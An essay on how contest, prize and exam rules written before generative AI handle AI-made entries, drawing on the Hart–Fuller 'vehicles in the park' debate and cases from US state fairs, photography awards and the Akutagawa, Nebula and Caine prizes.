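# Rules Written Before Capable AI: How Contests, Exams, Journals, Courts and Employers Have Coped

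## Following a rule's words while missing its purpose

Contests, universities, journals, research funders, courts and employers rely on written rules about who may submit what. Most of these rules predate machines that could paint a picture, write an essay, produce working software or prove a theorem. Generative AI can now do all of these, so a person can sometimes follow every word of a rule while defeating its purpose.

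Suppose an essay prize has a single rule, that an entry must be "the entrant's own unpublished work, under 2,000 words". An entrant types a one-line request into a chatbot and submits the 1,900-word reply unchanged. The entry is unpublished and within the word limit, and it is arguably the entrant's own work because nobody else claims it. But the organisers presumably set up the prize to find and encourage people who write well, and this entry doesn't show whether the entrant can write.

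A rule's purpose is what its makers wanted it to achieve. Following the wording usually serves that purpose, which is probably why so few organisers write the purpose down. *Letter compliance* is conduct that fits a rule's wording but not its purpose.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers usually discuss this gap through an example that H.L.A. Hart made famous. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bars an ordinary car, but it is harder to say whether it bars bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", since otherwise nobody could communicate through rules. Around the core lies what he called a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard one and lack others. Logic does not settle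 those cases, and somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. The example probably involved new machines from the start, since the legal scholar Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took it from a 1931 American case about whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a statute on stolen vehicles.

Hart returned to the park in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains why hard cases keep turning up. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is partly unsettled. Hart's example is an electric toy car. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park was worth the loss of cars, buses and motorcycles. They had not decided whether it was worth disappointing children with toy cars, because the question had never come up. When it does, they have to choose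 an answer because the rule doesn't contain one, and their choice makes their aim more definite.

The essay prize has this kind of unsettled aim. As long as every good essay came from a good essayist, the organisers didn't need to decide which of the two they wanted. So it is a little hasty to say that the chatbot entry defeats the rule's purpose, since the organisers may have to work out what that purpose was after the entry arrives.

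Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He denied that words alone settle even a rule's core cases. He argued that a noisy car is an easy case because it conflicts with any purpose the rule might plausibly have, whether quiet or the safety of people out for a stroll, and readers see this without stopping to think. Fuller then asked about some local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that anybody adopted the rule to keep out monuments.

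Fuller's other example comes closer to the AI cases. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and the police bring two men to court. One is a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train and was sitting upright, gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. The passenger broke the rule as written, though he is hardly the person the legislature had in mind. The man with the blanket is exactly that person, but because he hadn't slept, his is a case of letter compliance. The essay entrant is in the same position, at least on a generous reading of "own work".

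Schauer's article separates two problems that the debate tends to blur. The first is unclear language, as when competent speakers cannot tell whether roller skates count as a vehicle. The second is clear language that produces a bad answer. Schauer's clearest example of the second is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The state's law on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but not for murder. The majority, who refused Palmer the inheritance, and the dissenting judge agreed that the words, taken literally, gave it to him, but disagreed about whether to follow them. People can obey a rule's words and miss its purpose only if the words have some meaning of their own. Schauer points out that Fuller's truck is a striking example only because a truck really is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed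 a bed of poppies, the rule would have troubled nobody.

It is harder to say whether the organisers of the essay prize should then follow the rule's words or its purpose. There is a respectable case for the words. Schauer argues that we may have to accept an occasional bad result if we refuse to let judges, bureaucrats or police officers rewrite a rule whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. An entrant who read the prize's one rule and kept to it also has a fair complaint if the organisers enforce a condition they never announced.

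Against that, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, considers a gatekeeper whose employer has told her to keep vehicles out of the park. She lets in an ambulance. If the owner later asks whether any vehicles came in, she has to answer yes, so the word has kept its ordinary meaning. All the same she has followed the rule that the owner laid down, because no sensible person would take such an instruction to shut out ambulances. An organiser could argue in the same way that "own work" always carried an unspoken condition that a person wrote it. (The argument is weaker there, I should think anyone would grant, since an ambulance was a familiar thing when the owner spoke and an essay-writing machine was not.)

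Legal theorists still disagree. A reviewer at Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, began Schauer's article convinced that Hart was right, as most legal theorists appear to be, and finished it on Fuller's side. Hart himself partly conceded the point in a 1983 preface, accepting that a legal system could define a rule's core by its purpose instead of its language. Schauer takes the later Hart to mean that a legal system may consult purpose, and arguably should, but doesn't have to. In practice, people who run contests and journals can decide beforehand how much to fix in a rule's wording and how much to leave to whoever judges the case, as the law does when it requires "reasonable care".

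*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) reports an experiment on how ordinary people judge cases where a rule's words and purpose conflict. The researchers told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who, after a dog had run about barking, banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance. Each volunteer judged whether four of eight incidents broke the rule. Nearly everyone (96%) thought a badly behaved dog did, 90% thought a dog quiet enough to pass for a toy did, and 48% thought a guide dog did. Only 27% thought a robot dog broke the rule, although volunteers rated it nearly as annoying to customers as the badly behaved dog (4.6 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Across all the incidents, whether an incident involved a real dog predicted the verdict more strongly than how much it bothered people, though both mattered.

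The volunteers were mostly young and recruited through social media, and the scenario involved a restaurant rather than a literary prize. Still, the result suggests that an organiser who disqualifies an entry for violating a rule's purpose but not its words should expect many people to object. Further experiments by Struchiner and colleagues found that people gave more weight to whether the person deserved blame when they judged spontaneously, and followed the text more closely when conditions encouraged analysis. An angry public and a careful committee could therefore both act in good faith and still read the same contest rule differently.

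### Four hidden assumptions

Rule-makers rarely write down a condition that nobody can break. A *hidden assumption* is something a rule relies on without stating it, and a *capability jump* is a change in what AI can do large enough to make such an assumption false. A rule may therefore work well one year and fail the next, even though its text hasn't changed. Four assumptions come up often.

One is that a person does the work. A short-story prize asks for a story that nobody has published, and a chatbot's story qualifies.

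Another assumption is that tools can only assist. A photography contest allows "any editing software", by which its organisers meant tools for cropping and colour correction, and an entrant uses the software to make the whole picture. This differs from the assumption that a person does the work, because here the organisers considered machines and explicitly allowed them, but underestimated how much a machine would come to do.

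Many institutions also assume that each submission takes effort. A magazine that promises to read everything it receives can keep that promise only while a story takes days or weeks to write. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to keep volume down, and that the people receiving submissions now cannot keep up. Even if every submission is proper, a thousand honest letters from readers who each had help from a chatbot will swamp a small newspaper just as a thousand fraudulent ones would.

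The last assumption is that a good result shows its maker's ability. An employer sets a programming problem and interviews whoever solves it, to learn about the programmer rather than to use the solution. Examinations work the same way. The assumption is unnecessary when people want the result itself. A hospital that needs a working scheduling program can test the program and need not care much who or what wrote it.

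The essay prize relies on all four at once, which is common, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. If the organisers limited each person to one entry, they would have less to read but would know no more about who can write.

### Sorting the cases

Incidents involving AI and rules fall into four kinds, though much public argument treats them all as cheating. It helps to start with the rule's words, read as an informed person would have read them when the rule came out. If they plainly forbid what the person did, the case is a breach of a clear rule. If they plainly allow it, the case is letter compliance if the conduct defeats the rule's purpose, and simply permitted conduct otherwise. If informed readers can honestly disagree about whether the words cover the conduct, the case is a disputed reading and falls in Hart's penumbra.

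Small changes of wording move the same chatbot essay from one heading to another:

| Wording of the prize rule | How the chatbot essay sorts |
|---|---|
| "No AI-generated text" | Breach of a clear rule |
| "Unpublished, and under 2,000 words" | Letter compliance |
| "The entrant's own unpublished work, under 2,000 words" | Disputed reading |

The dispute is over the word "own", which can mean that the entrant made the essay or that it belongs only to the entrant. Strictly speaking, the prize in the opening example is therefore not a clear case of following a rule's wording. Many real contest rules also use the word "own".

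The test's weak point is the evidence about purpose. Organisers who explain a rule's purpose after an embarrassing result have a reason to say it was obvious. What they wrote when they adopted the rule is better evidence, and so is what they use results for, such as awarding degrees or offering jobs. A later rewrite of the rule is ambiguous evidence, because it may close a real gap or only spell out what everyone had understood.

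Lying about AI use under an explicit ban violates both the rule's words and its purpose. An example is an entrant who submits AI-generated text to a prize that bans it and signs a statement that no AI was involved. People paid others to write their essays long before chatbots existed. AI makes such cheating cheaper and harder to catch, which is a serious enforcement problem, but it does not show that the rule-makers assumed anything false about what their words covered. Such cases therefore serve only as a contrast here. Schneier and Sanders draw a similar line for job seekers. They see no harm in using AI to polish a résumé, since wealthy applicants have long been able to get that help from other people, but they object when applicants use it to lie about their identity or experience.

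### What changed between 2022 and 2026

At the start of 2022, an organiser could still largely take all four assumptions for granted. Image generators reached the general public that summer, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions because it was being flooded with AI-written stories. In February 2026, Schneier and Sanders listed newspapers, academic journals, legislatures, courts and AI conferences among the places with the same problem. They thought it unlikely that editors or software could keep telling human prose from machine prose.

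Mathematics shows how far the change had gone by the end of 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had turned the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checked code in 11 days, with limited human guidance. People had expected the job to take years. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

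The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) then certified that the proof was correct. The programs don't measure how much of the mathematics was Alpöge's and how much was Claude's.

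## Art and photography contests at American state fairs

American state fairs award ribbons and small cash prizes for livestock, quilts, cakes and pictures. In August 2022, the Colorado State Fair gave its first prize for digital art by emerging artists to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Jason Allen, who runs a tabletop game studio, made the picture with Midjourney, a program that generates images from typed descriptions.

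### Colorado and the disclosure rule

The fair's rules did not mention AI. They defined digital art as any artistic practice using digital technology "as part of the creative or presentation process". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, Allen typed words and phrases into Midjourney and chose three of the more than 900 renderings it produced. He adjusted those in Photoshop, raised their resolution with another program and printed them on canvas. The work took about 80 hours. He entered all three at $11 each, and the winner earned him $300.

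Allen's work fits the definition easily. Even if "as part of" implies that an artist must supply the rest, Allen chose among hundreds of pictures and edited the ones he liked. The definition also covers "presentation", so somebody who displayed a watercolour on a tablet could probably have entered too.

Allen had not hidden the program either. He submitted the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (Roose, 2022) reports that a spokeswoman for the state agriculture department, which oversees the fair, considered that adequate disclosure. The two judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but both told her afterwards that they would have given Allen the top prize even if they had. Scott Stoller, the fair's general manager, told a local television station that nobody who looked through the requirements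 had come forward to show a violation (KOAA, *Controversial AI-created artwork that won first place, sparks changes*).

Many artists still called the win cheating. The category's definition allowed what Allen did and didn't state a purpose, so whether he defeated its purpose depends on what the fair wanted to reward. He complied only with the wording if the fair wanted to reward skill with digital tools, but he also served the purpose if it wanted striking pictures. The judges' remarks favour the second view, although by then they were defending a choice they had already made in public.

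Like Hart's rule-maker faced with the toy car, the fair had to decide a case its rules hadn't foreseen, and it chose to allow AI art. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reports that from 2023 artists had to "disclose if art or artwork was created using an Artificial Intelligence Generator". Stoller told KOAA that digital artists would also have to name their medium, whether Photoshop or Midjourney. The judges would see this and use their discretion, and visitors would see it when the work went on display. Allen objected that the declaration was a "discriminatory mark" against AI art.

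Artists entered 55 digital works that year and had used AI for 19 of them. No AI work won either of the two first prizes, one for professionals and one for emerging artists, but Lise Swanson's AI-generated *Sedimental* came third among the professionals. Allen entered again and missed the top three, though one of his pieces won a sponsored award. AI works made up about a third of the entries and apparently took one of the six top places. Judges may well have marked them down, but the sample is far too small to show it. Axios' *Why the Ohio State Fair AI poster struck a nerve* mentions research led by the psychologist Danica Dillion in which people consistently rated the same creative works lower when told that AI had made them.

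The 2023 rule would not have changed the result that prompted it. Allen had already named Midjourney on his entry. The rule would also have required him to declare the use of AI, so the judges would have understood how the image was made, but they said this would have made no difference to them. Under the rule, though, a losing artist can no longer complain that the judges did not know an entry used AI.

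The Colorado State Fair's *2026 Fine Arts Exhibition Competition and Entry Requirements* (2026) keeps the disclosure rule. Its definition of digital art now ends with the words "including art created using an Artificial Intelligence Generator", which settles the argument of 2022 for that category. Another clause leaves some doubt. All entries must be original, and original art has to come straight from the artist's hand or from "a tool controlled by their hand(s)". A brush or a mouse clearly qualifies, but Midjourney fits less easily because the hand controls only the typing. Presumably the specific mention of AI generators prevails over the general clause, since the fair would otherwise be inviting entries it had to reject.

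The same handbook uses percentages to separate photography from digital art. A picture with colour correction of 20% or less stays in the photography category, yet editing a photograph "by more than 10%" makes it digitally manipulated. The handbook does not explain how to measure either percentage.

### A disclosed AI poster in Ohio

The Ohio State Fair has allowed AI in its official poster contest since the contest began in 2024, as long as entrants disclose it, according to Axios. The 2026 contest had a patriotic theme to mark 250 years of American independence, and entrants had to disclose their medium, Ohio Ag Connection reported. An AI-generated poster beat 37 others and won its maker $1,000 and free daily entry to the fair.

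Reddit users soon found that the poster showed racing pigs with the wrong numbers, blurry objects and the Liberty Bell, which is in Philadelphia. They called it "AI slop". The poster had broken no rule, but the fair announced a rule change for the following year.

Ohio's trouble suggests that Colorado's rule did not solve the problem. The two fairs had much the same rule, and entrants in Ohio knew that AI was allowed if they declared it. People were angry anyway, because they objected to the poster winning, and a disclosure rule leaves the judges to decide whether an AI poster should win. Perhaps the organisers assumed in 2024 that an AI poster would rarely be good enough, or that judges who knew about the AI would prefer somebody's drawing. If so, their rule relied on an unstated assumption even though they wrote it with AI in mind.

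The purpose of Ohio's contest is better documented than that of Colorado's, because the organisers described it before the dispute began. When it announced its first winner, the Ohio State Fair (2024) explained that many fairs hold poster contests so that local artists can "demonstrate their talents" in a piece that represents the fair. By that account, the 2026 winner complied with the letter of the rule, which expressly permitted it, but not with the contest's purpose. But the fair also needed a poster that would reproduce well on postcards and advertising. For that purpose, it makes little difference who or what drew the pigs, as long as their numbers are right. The organisers did not have to rank these two aims when only artists could make a decent poster. Paul Shovlin, who teaches AI and digital rhetoric at Ohio University, told Axios that the argument was about what a community thinks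 creative recognition should reward. Axios adds that such a result can be especially damaging to a fair, which exists to celebrate hard-working makers and growers.

The contest page of the Ohio State Fair has included the sentence "The use of AI is prohibited in this competition." This is presumably the wording for 2027, since it is hard to reconcile with what Axios reports about 2026. Gene Strickland, who teaches digital art at a community college in Columbus, took second place in 2026. He drew his poster in Photoshop with a drawing tablet, but told Columbus State (2026) that he had used AI tools early on to explore possible visual directions. If the organisers applied the ban literally, it would exclude his poster as well as the winner's, although nobody could detect his use of AI by looking at the finished work.

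The Ohio State Fair has a narrower rule for its fine arts show. Artists may use AI "only as a supporting element" and must disclose it. The fair may disqualify work generated mainly or entirely by AI. The rule would probably allow Strickland's method but not the winning poster's. For work that falls between the two, somebody has to decide whether the AI only supported the artist.

Iowa also has a permissive rule and a strict one. The Blue Ribbon Foundation's *T-Shirt Design Contest* (2026), which raises money to restore the state fairgrounds, accepted everything from hand-drawn ideas to AI-generated pictures and let the public vote for a favourite. After receiving feedback, the foundation promised to review the rules before 2027. Opportunity Iowa's *Contest and Exhibition Guidelines*, which cover another exhibition at the Iowa State Fair, exclude work that is "purely AI-generated". Artists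 who used AI as an aid must list the tools, describe their process and state the extent of the human input.

### An embellished ram in Maryland

In August 2026 Guy Alston's *The R.A.M.* won the $11 first prize in Neon Lights, a special class in the Maryland State Fair's photography contest. Bensimon (2026) reports in *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* that the class allowed "embellished" pictures and that the win caused an outcry.

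The Maryland State Fair's *Section H* (2026) sets out the rules and does not mention AI. Rule 7 covers Photoshop. In the ordinary classes "less is more", and entrants may remove red eye, crop, adjust the angle and press the sharpen button once. In the embellishment classes, the fair tells entrants to "go hog wild". Neon Lights was marked "May be embellished". The same Rule 7 appeared in the Maryland State Fair's *Section H* (2024), when the class open to embellishment was Architectural Detail, so the fair did not write the rule in response to this ram.

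The permission to "go hog wild" was very broad, which supports the winner's case. So do the criteria for judging the class, which were composition, print quality, centre of interest, a strong image and overall presentation, including the mat around the print. None of them concerns how the entrant made the picture.

The Baltimore photographer Michael Wriston (2026) disagreed, arguing in *An open letter to the Board of Directors* that the award went against both the spirit of the contest and its rules. He did not consider the picture a photograph, because it did not appear to have involved a camera or a lens and looked like the product of a text prompt. A clause in the rules that he doesn't cite supports his argument. Under it, exhibitors in a class for heirloom pictures need not have taken the photograph. That exemption would be pointless unless exhibitors in the other classes had to take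 their own.

The two sides differ over a fact as much as over a word. One cannot embellish a photograph without having a photograph. Bensimon describes an AI-altered photo, and if Alston began with a picture he had taken, Rule 7 gave him a very free hand with it. If a program generated the whole scene, as Wriston believed, there was nothing for him to embellish and the permission never applied. The case therefore counts as a disputed reading, and looking harder at the print will not settle it. (A stickler might add that Rule 7 speaks only of Photoshop. That would not get the critics far, because Photoshop has had generative tools of its own since 2023.)

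Wriston asked the board to take back the prize, ban AI-generated images, make entrants attest that they had taken their pictures with a camera, and explain whether the judges had known. By September 12, less than three weeks after entrants had delivered their prints, the backlash had prompted new rules on generative AI. Wriston was especially bothered that this had happened over $11. Image generators take so little effort to use that a small reward may no longer discourage people from stretching a contest's rules.

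### Two artists who tested the categories

Colorado's handbook defines photography as making durable images "by recording light". A contest that uses this definition excludes AI-generated pictures without mentioning AI. Two artists have shown, in opposite ways, that such a definition achieves little when judges see only the image.

Boris Eldagsen, an artist in Berlin, won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards in March 2023 with *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, a picture of two women that he had made with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. He turned the prize down. Mollman (2023), in *‘Promptography’*, quotes him as saying that he applied "as cheeky monkey" to find out whether photography competitions were prepared for AI images, and he concluded that they were not. Eldagsen is enthusiastic about image generators, which he says give him absolute freedom as an artist, but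 he thinks AI images differ from photographs and should not compete with them for the same award. He likes the word "promptography" for AI images.

Allen drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experience. He told KOAA that he saw no need to distinguish between work made with a paintbrush, Photoshop or AI, because all of it is art. The categories the two men entered help reconcile their views. Allen's was open to anything digital, so Midjourney was just another program. Eldagsen entered a photography award, whose name at least suggests the use of a camera, although its "creative" category implies some freedom to alter the picture afterwards.

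The other test came in 2024, when a photographer who works under the name Miles Astray entered a real photograph in a contest's category for AI-generated images. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won*, he got up at dawn to visit a beach in Aruba where flamingos live, and photographed one bending its neck to scratch itself with its beak. Its head is hidden, so the bird looks like a ball of pink feathers on legs. Astray barely edited the photo. He wanted to "prove that human-made content has not lost its relevance".

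His motive was friendlier than most, but by the test used for the other cases he broke a clear rule, because no reading of it would count a photograph of a flamingo as an AI-generated image. The case matters for organisers who are considering a separate category for AI, which Colorado's officials have said they might create if AI entries become more common. A separate category determines which works compete with each other, but it doesn't help anyone find out which category a picture belongs in. In both of these contests, the organisers learned the truth because the artist told them.

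### Asking for the original file

Entrants who want to win will not usually disclose that they used AI. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) reports that the winner of Nikon's Small World in Motion contest lost the title in October 2026 after scientists noticed signs of AI-generated footage. The contest is open to films and time-lapse sequences taken through a microscope, so both the wording and the purpose of the rule excluded generated footage, but the judges missed the breach. Similarly, staff at the camera maker Hasselblad voted an AI image into the 70 finalists of its 2026 Masters competition. DIYPhotography's *Hasselblad Disqualifies AI image from Masters 2026 Competition, Replaces Finalist* notes that the company removed the image before the jury of photographers had looked at any entries.

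A better definition would not have helped Nikon or Hasselblad. One remedy is to ask for the raw file, which many cameras can save. It holds what the sensor recorded before any editing, so an organiser can compare it with the submitted picture. A reader who commented on Wriston's letter passed on a proposal to require raw files from anyone who edits a photograph, along with the data that cameras attach to a picture about the model and settings. That data is easy to alter, so the raw file is more useful. In Maryland, it could have shown whether the picture of the ram was taken with a camera.

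Without a raw file, people argue from whatever they can see. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation charity, gave the grand prize in its photography contest to a picture of a great horned owl under a red and green night sky. PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026) reports that nearly everyone who commented on the announcement accused the photographer of using AI. One critic doubted that there could have been red auroras over Pawhuska, Oklahoma, in June 2025. The federation verified that there had been a strong geomagnetic storm at the time. This made the sky believable but did not settle whether the picture was a single photograph, a composite of several or AI-generated. A raw file would have been much better evidence of that.

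Original files can also protect people who have done nothing wrong. Visitors to the Kentucky State Fair in 2026 decided that some of the winning photographs looked too glossy to be real. The rules required "the original work of the entrant" and did not address AI. WDRB's *Fairgoers accuse some winning Kentucky State Fair photography entries of using AI* reports that the television station ran the suspect pictures through an AI detector, which flagged several, but such software makes mistakes, so the result proved nothing. Fair officials did not believe that any entry was AI-generated. One photographer replied online that she had used Photoshop and Lightroom, an ordinary photo editor, and was still learning. If the fair had collected original files, it could have used them to answer the suspicions about her work.

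Organisers of contests for other kinds of art can ask for equivalent proof. The Larimer County Farmers' Market in Colorado held a poster contest whose one rule was no AI, then heard complaints that some entries were AI-generated. VandenEinde (2026) reports in *AI or artist?* that the organisers talked to the artists about how they had worked and asked for proof. One artist showed them the carved linoleum block used to print the picture.

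Camera files have limits as proof. A determined cheat can photograph a printed AI image and get a genuine camera file. More often, the file will show that an honest photographer started with a real scene and changed it, and the organisers still have to decide how much change is too much. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) points out that many contests ban AI without distinguishing software that removes the grain from a dark photograph from software that invents part of the scene. Opportunity Iowa's guidelines try to make that distinction by allowing AI in photography only as a filter on a picture that somebody took with a camera. This rule would exclude Eldagsen's image of two women, but the organisers still have to decide what counts as a filter.

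## Literary prizes and AI-written text

Literary prize organizers rely heavily on what authors tell them about their use of AI, because a finished story doesn't show which program, if any, supplied its sentences. A photographer accused of using AI can hand over the camera's raw file, but a writer has only drafts and notes. Organizers also have to decide what to ask, because writers now use the same software to check spelling, try out phrases and draft whole scenes.

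### Rie Kudan and the Akutagawa Prize

In January 2024 Rie Kudan (also spelled Qudan) won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most prestigious award for newer writers, for her novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. In her acceptance speech, she said the book was "written by making full use of a generative AI like ChatGPT" and estimated that "probably about 5% of the whole text" came directly from the AI (The Japan Times, 2024).

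Kudan later explained where the 5% came from. The novel's narrator talks to a chatbot, and according to The Japan Times (2025), Kudan took the chatbot's side of the conversation from ChatGPT. Readers of those lines already know that the speaker is a machine. But she also told the broadcaster NHK that the novel "really started with chatGPT" and that she had made full use of it to conceive the story. By her own account, then, ChatGPT also contributed a good deal of the idea, which a percentage of the text doesn't measure.

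The prize's terms gave nobody grounds to object. They require literary fiction by a new or rising author, already published in a magazine, and they assume that the author wrote it. Authors do not enter themselves, so Kudan signed no entry form and had promised nothing about her methods. By the test used for the state fairs, this looks more like permitted conduct than compliance with only the letter of the rules. A prize for rising novelists can reasonably reward one who used AI to write an AI character's lines. AFP's *Japan literary star not ashamed to use ChatGPT* reports that a judge had praised the novel as "almost flawless".

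AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* reports that Japanese award bodies began to re-evaluate their terms after Kudan's remarks. It also mentions a Chinese professor who had won an award the year before with a novel generated by AI in three hours using 66 prompts. A rule based only on whether a book contains AI text would treat his novel and Kudan's alike.

### Two Nebula rules in one day

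The Nebula Awards honour science fiction and fantasy, and members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) choose the winners. SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* require every work to have "at least one (1) credited writer". An entirely AI-generated novel meets that condition if a person is named as its writer. In 2025 the association added two clauses on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

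SFWA announced the Nebula rules on December 19 in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). Works "wholly written using generative large language model (LLM) tools" were ineligible. Writers who had "used LLMs at any point during the writing process" had to disclose it when they accepted a nomination, and the ballot would include a description of that use. The association's president, Kate Ristau, said voters could then decide for themselves. Its vice president, Anthony Eichenlaub, used the phrase "Trust the voters" to sum up much of the thinking behind that year's revisions.

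The word "wholly" excluded very little, because an LLM had not wholly written a novel if a person wrote the last sentence. The science fiction journalist Jason Sanford reported that the AI clauses caused more outrage than any other change that year. According to Gizmodo, authors and fans objected mainly to the disclosure clause, presumably because it confirmed that partly AI-written work could reach the ballot.

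Within hours the SFWA board had voted twice to change the wording. Ristau (2025), in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards*, set the old and new texts side by side. The first clause now excluded works "written, either wholly or partially, by generative large language model (LLM) tools". The second still required disclosure of LLM use at any point, but replaced the promise to inform voters with "and those works will be disqualified". Three days later the board apologised and admitted that its "approach and wording was wrong".

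The replacement drew objections from the other side. Friedman (2025) quotes Sanford's warning against a "witch hunt against writers" in which people dissect every story for traces of an LLM. She also describes an open letter from the writer Erin Underwood, who argued that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility. The letter had attracted nearly 150 responses by the end of the year. Bernoff also criticised the reversal in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*.

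The new disclosure clause is also odd, since it asks writers to disclose AI use when doing so can only disqualify them. It excludes honest nominees who consulted a chatbot even once, while those who keep quiet about it run little risk.

In February 2026 the association published guidance on what the clauses meant, in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026). Here is how a writer would fare who had used AI for research, for a spelling check or for a single paragraph:

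| Use of AI | First version | Same-day replacement | February 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Eligible, with disclosure | Disqualified, if research is part of "the writing process" | Database searches acceptable; chatbot questions on neither list |
| Spelling check | Eligible; disclosure needed if the checker uses an LLM | Disqualified if the checker uses an LLM | Acceptable |
| One paragraph of AI text | Eligible, with disclosure | Disqualified | Disqualified |

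The board's replacement rule has the opposite fault to the first version. It catches people the board surely never meant to disqualify, such as a novelist who used a spelling checker, much as a ban on sleeping in a railway station catches Fuller's dozing passenger. The guidance corrects this with examples. It treats any AI-drafted language, changes of tone or style, and pasted text as disqualifying, but accepts spelling checks and "rules-based editing tools". The rule itself still covers LLM use "at any point". If the examples don't settle a case, the awards commissioner decides, and the author can appeal to a committee and then to the board. The association concedes that nobody can determine perfectly whether a writer used an LLM, so it relies on authors' good-faith statements.

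### The Caine Prize investigates a winner

The Caine Prize for African Writing, which awards £10,000 for a short story, did not mention AI in its 2026 entry criteria (*HOW TO ENTER*). A publisher had to submit the story, which had to be 3,000 to 10,000 words long and published in print or online within the previous five years. The author had to be alive, over 18, and either a national of an African country or the child of a parent who was African by birth or nationality. None of these conditions required the author to have composed the story. The organisers perhaps expected publishers to have checked this already.

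Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter", about a boy whose family falls on hard times. Within days, *The Atlantic* published an article by Vauhini Vara titled "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems To Be AI". Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that the AI detector Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated, except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza replied that he had written every word and that the story drew on his own family's life. He answered the suggestion that it differed from his earlier work by saying that writers change styles and can improve a good deal in five years.

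The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) records the arguments that followed. Vara cited Pangram's internal research, which showed that its verdicts were rarely wrong, although all such detectors make some mistakes. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, wished that the magazine had investigated further before "tainting this winner". African writers suggested that such accusations mainly targeted authors who weren't white. Earlier that year, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad had faced similar allegations over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the Canadian-Haitian novelist Thélyson Orélien had withdrawn from the Goncourt, France's leading literary award, while denying using AI.

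The trustees' review lasted a month, and they published the result on the Caine Prize's *Press* page on November 11. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, the magazine that first ran the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the data stored in Kundizeza's draft files and found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza worked on the story from April to June 2025 and corresponded at length with the poet who had inspired it. The review "found no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI", and the award stood.

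This is much better evidence than a detector score, though not quite as good as a raw file. Editing time alone cannot show where a sentence came from, because a person can spend hours typing out and revising a chatbot's text. Interviews and letters about how a story developed are harder to invent afterwards, and here they supported the author. If the review had gone against the author, the trustees would have had no written rule to apply unless the separate terms for shortlisted writers covered AI. Without one, they would have had to argue that an "author" is by definition somebody who composes the text.

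The Caine Prize wrote a rule on AI for 2027. Publishers must make an AI declaration for each story they submit, and so must every shortlisted writer. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its process for reviewing them. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) summarises the accompanying policy. AI-generated text is ineligible even if a writer has edited or rewritten it, and so are stories translated by AI, but writers may use grammar and spelling tools. Nobody acting for the prize may run an entry through an AI detector without the writer's consent.

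The clause on translation follows from the older rules, which already treated translators as creators. If a translated story had won in 2026, the translator would have received 30% of the prize money. The Nebula rules treat translators as co-authors when a work wins, so a machine-translated novel would probably violate their ban too.

Publishers may find their declaration hard to make. If the prize keeps its five-year window, a small magazine will have to vouch for stories it accepted in 2022, when few editors thought to ask authors about AI, and it can only repeat what the author says now. The consent clause binds only the prize. Every eligible story is already published, so a journalist can still scan the winner without asking anyone.

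### Where checking turns into writing

A program can correct a novelist's spelling, fix a verb, shorten a clumsy sentence, suggest how the paragraph might continue, or draft the rest of the scene. Most people would call the first step checking and the last one writing, but each step differs little from the one before. When ordinary software corrected only spelling and grammar, a prize could ask for "the author's original work" without specifying how much help from software was allowed.

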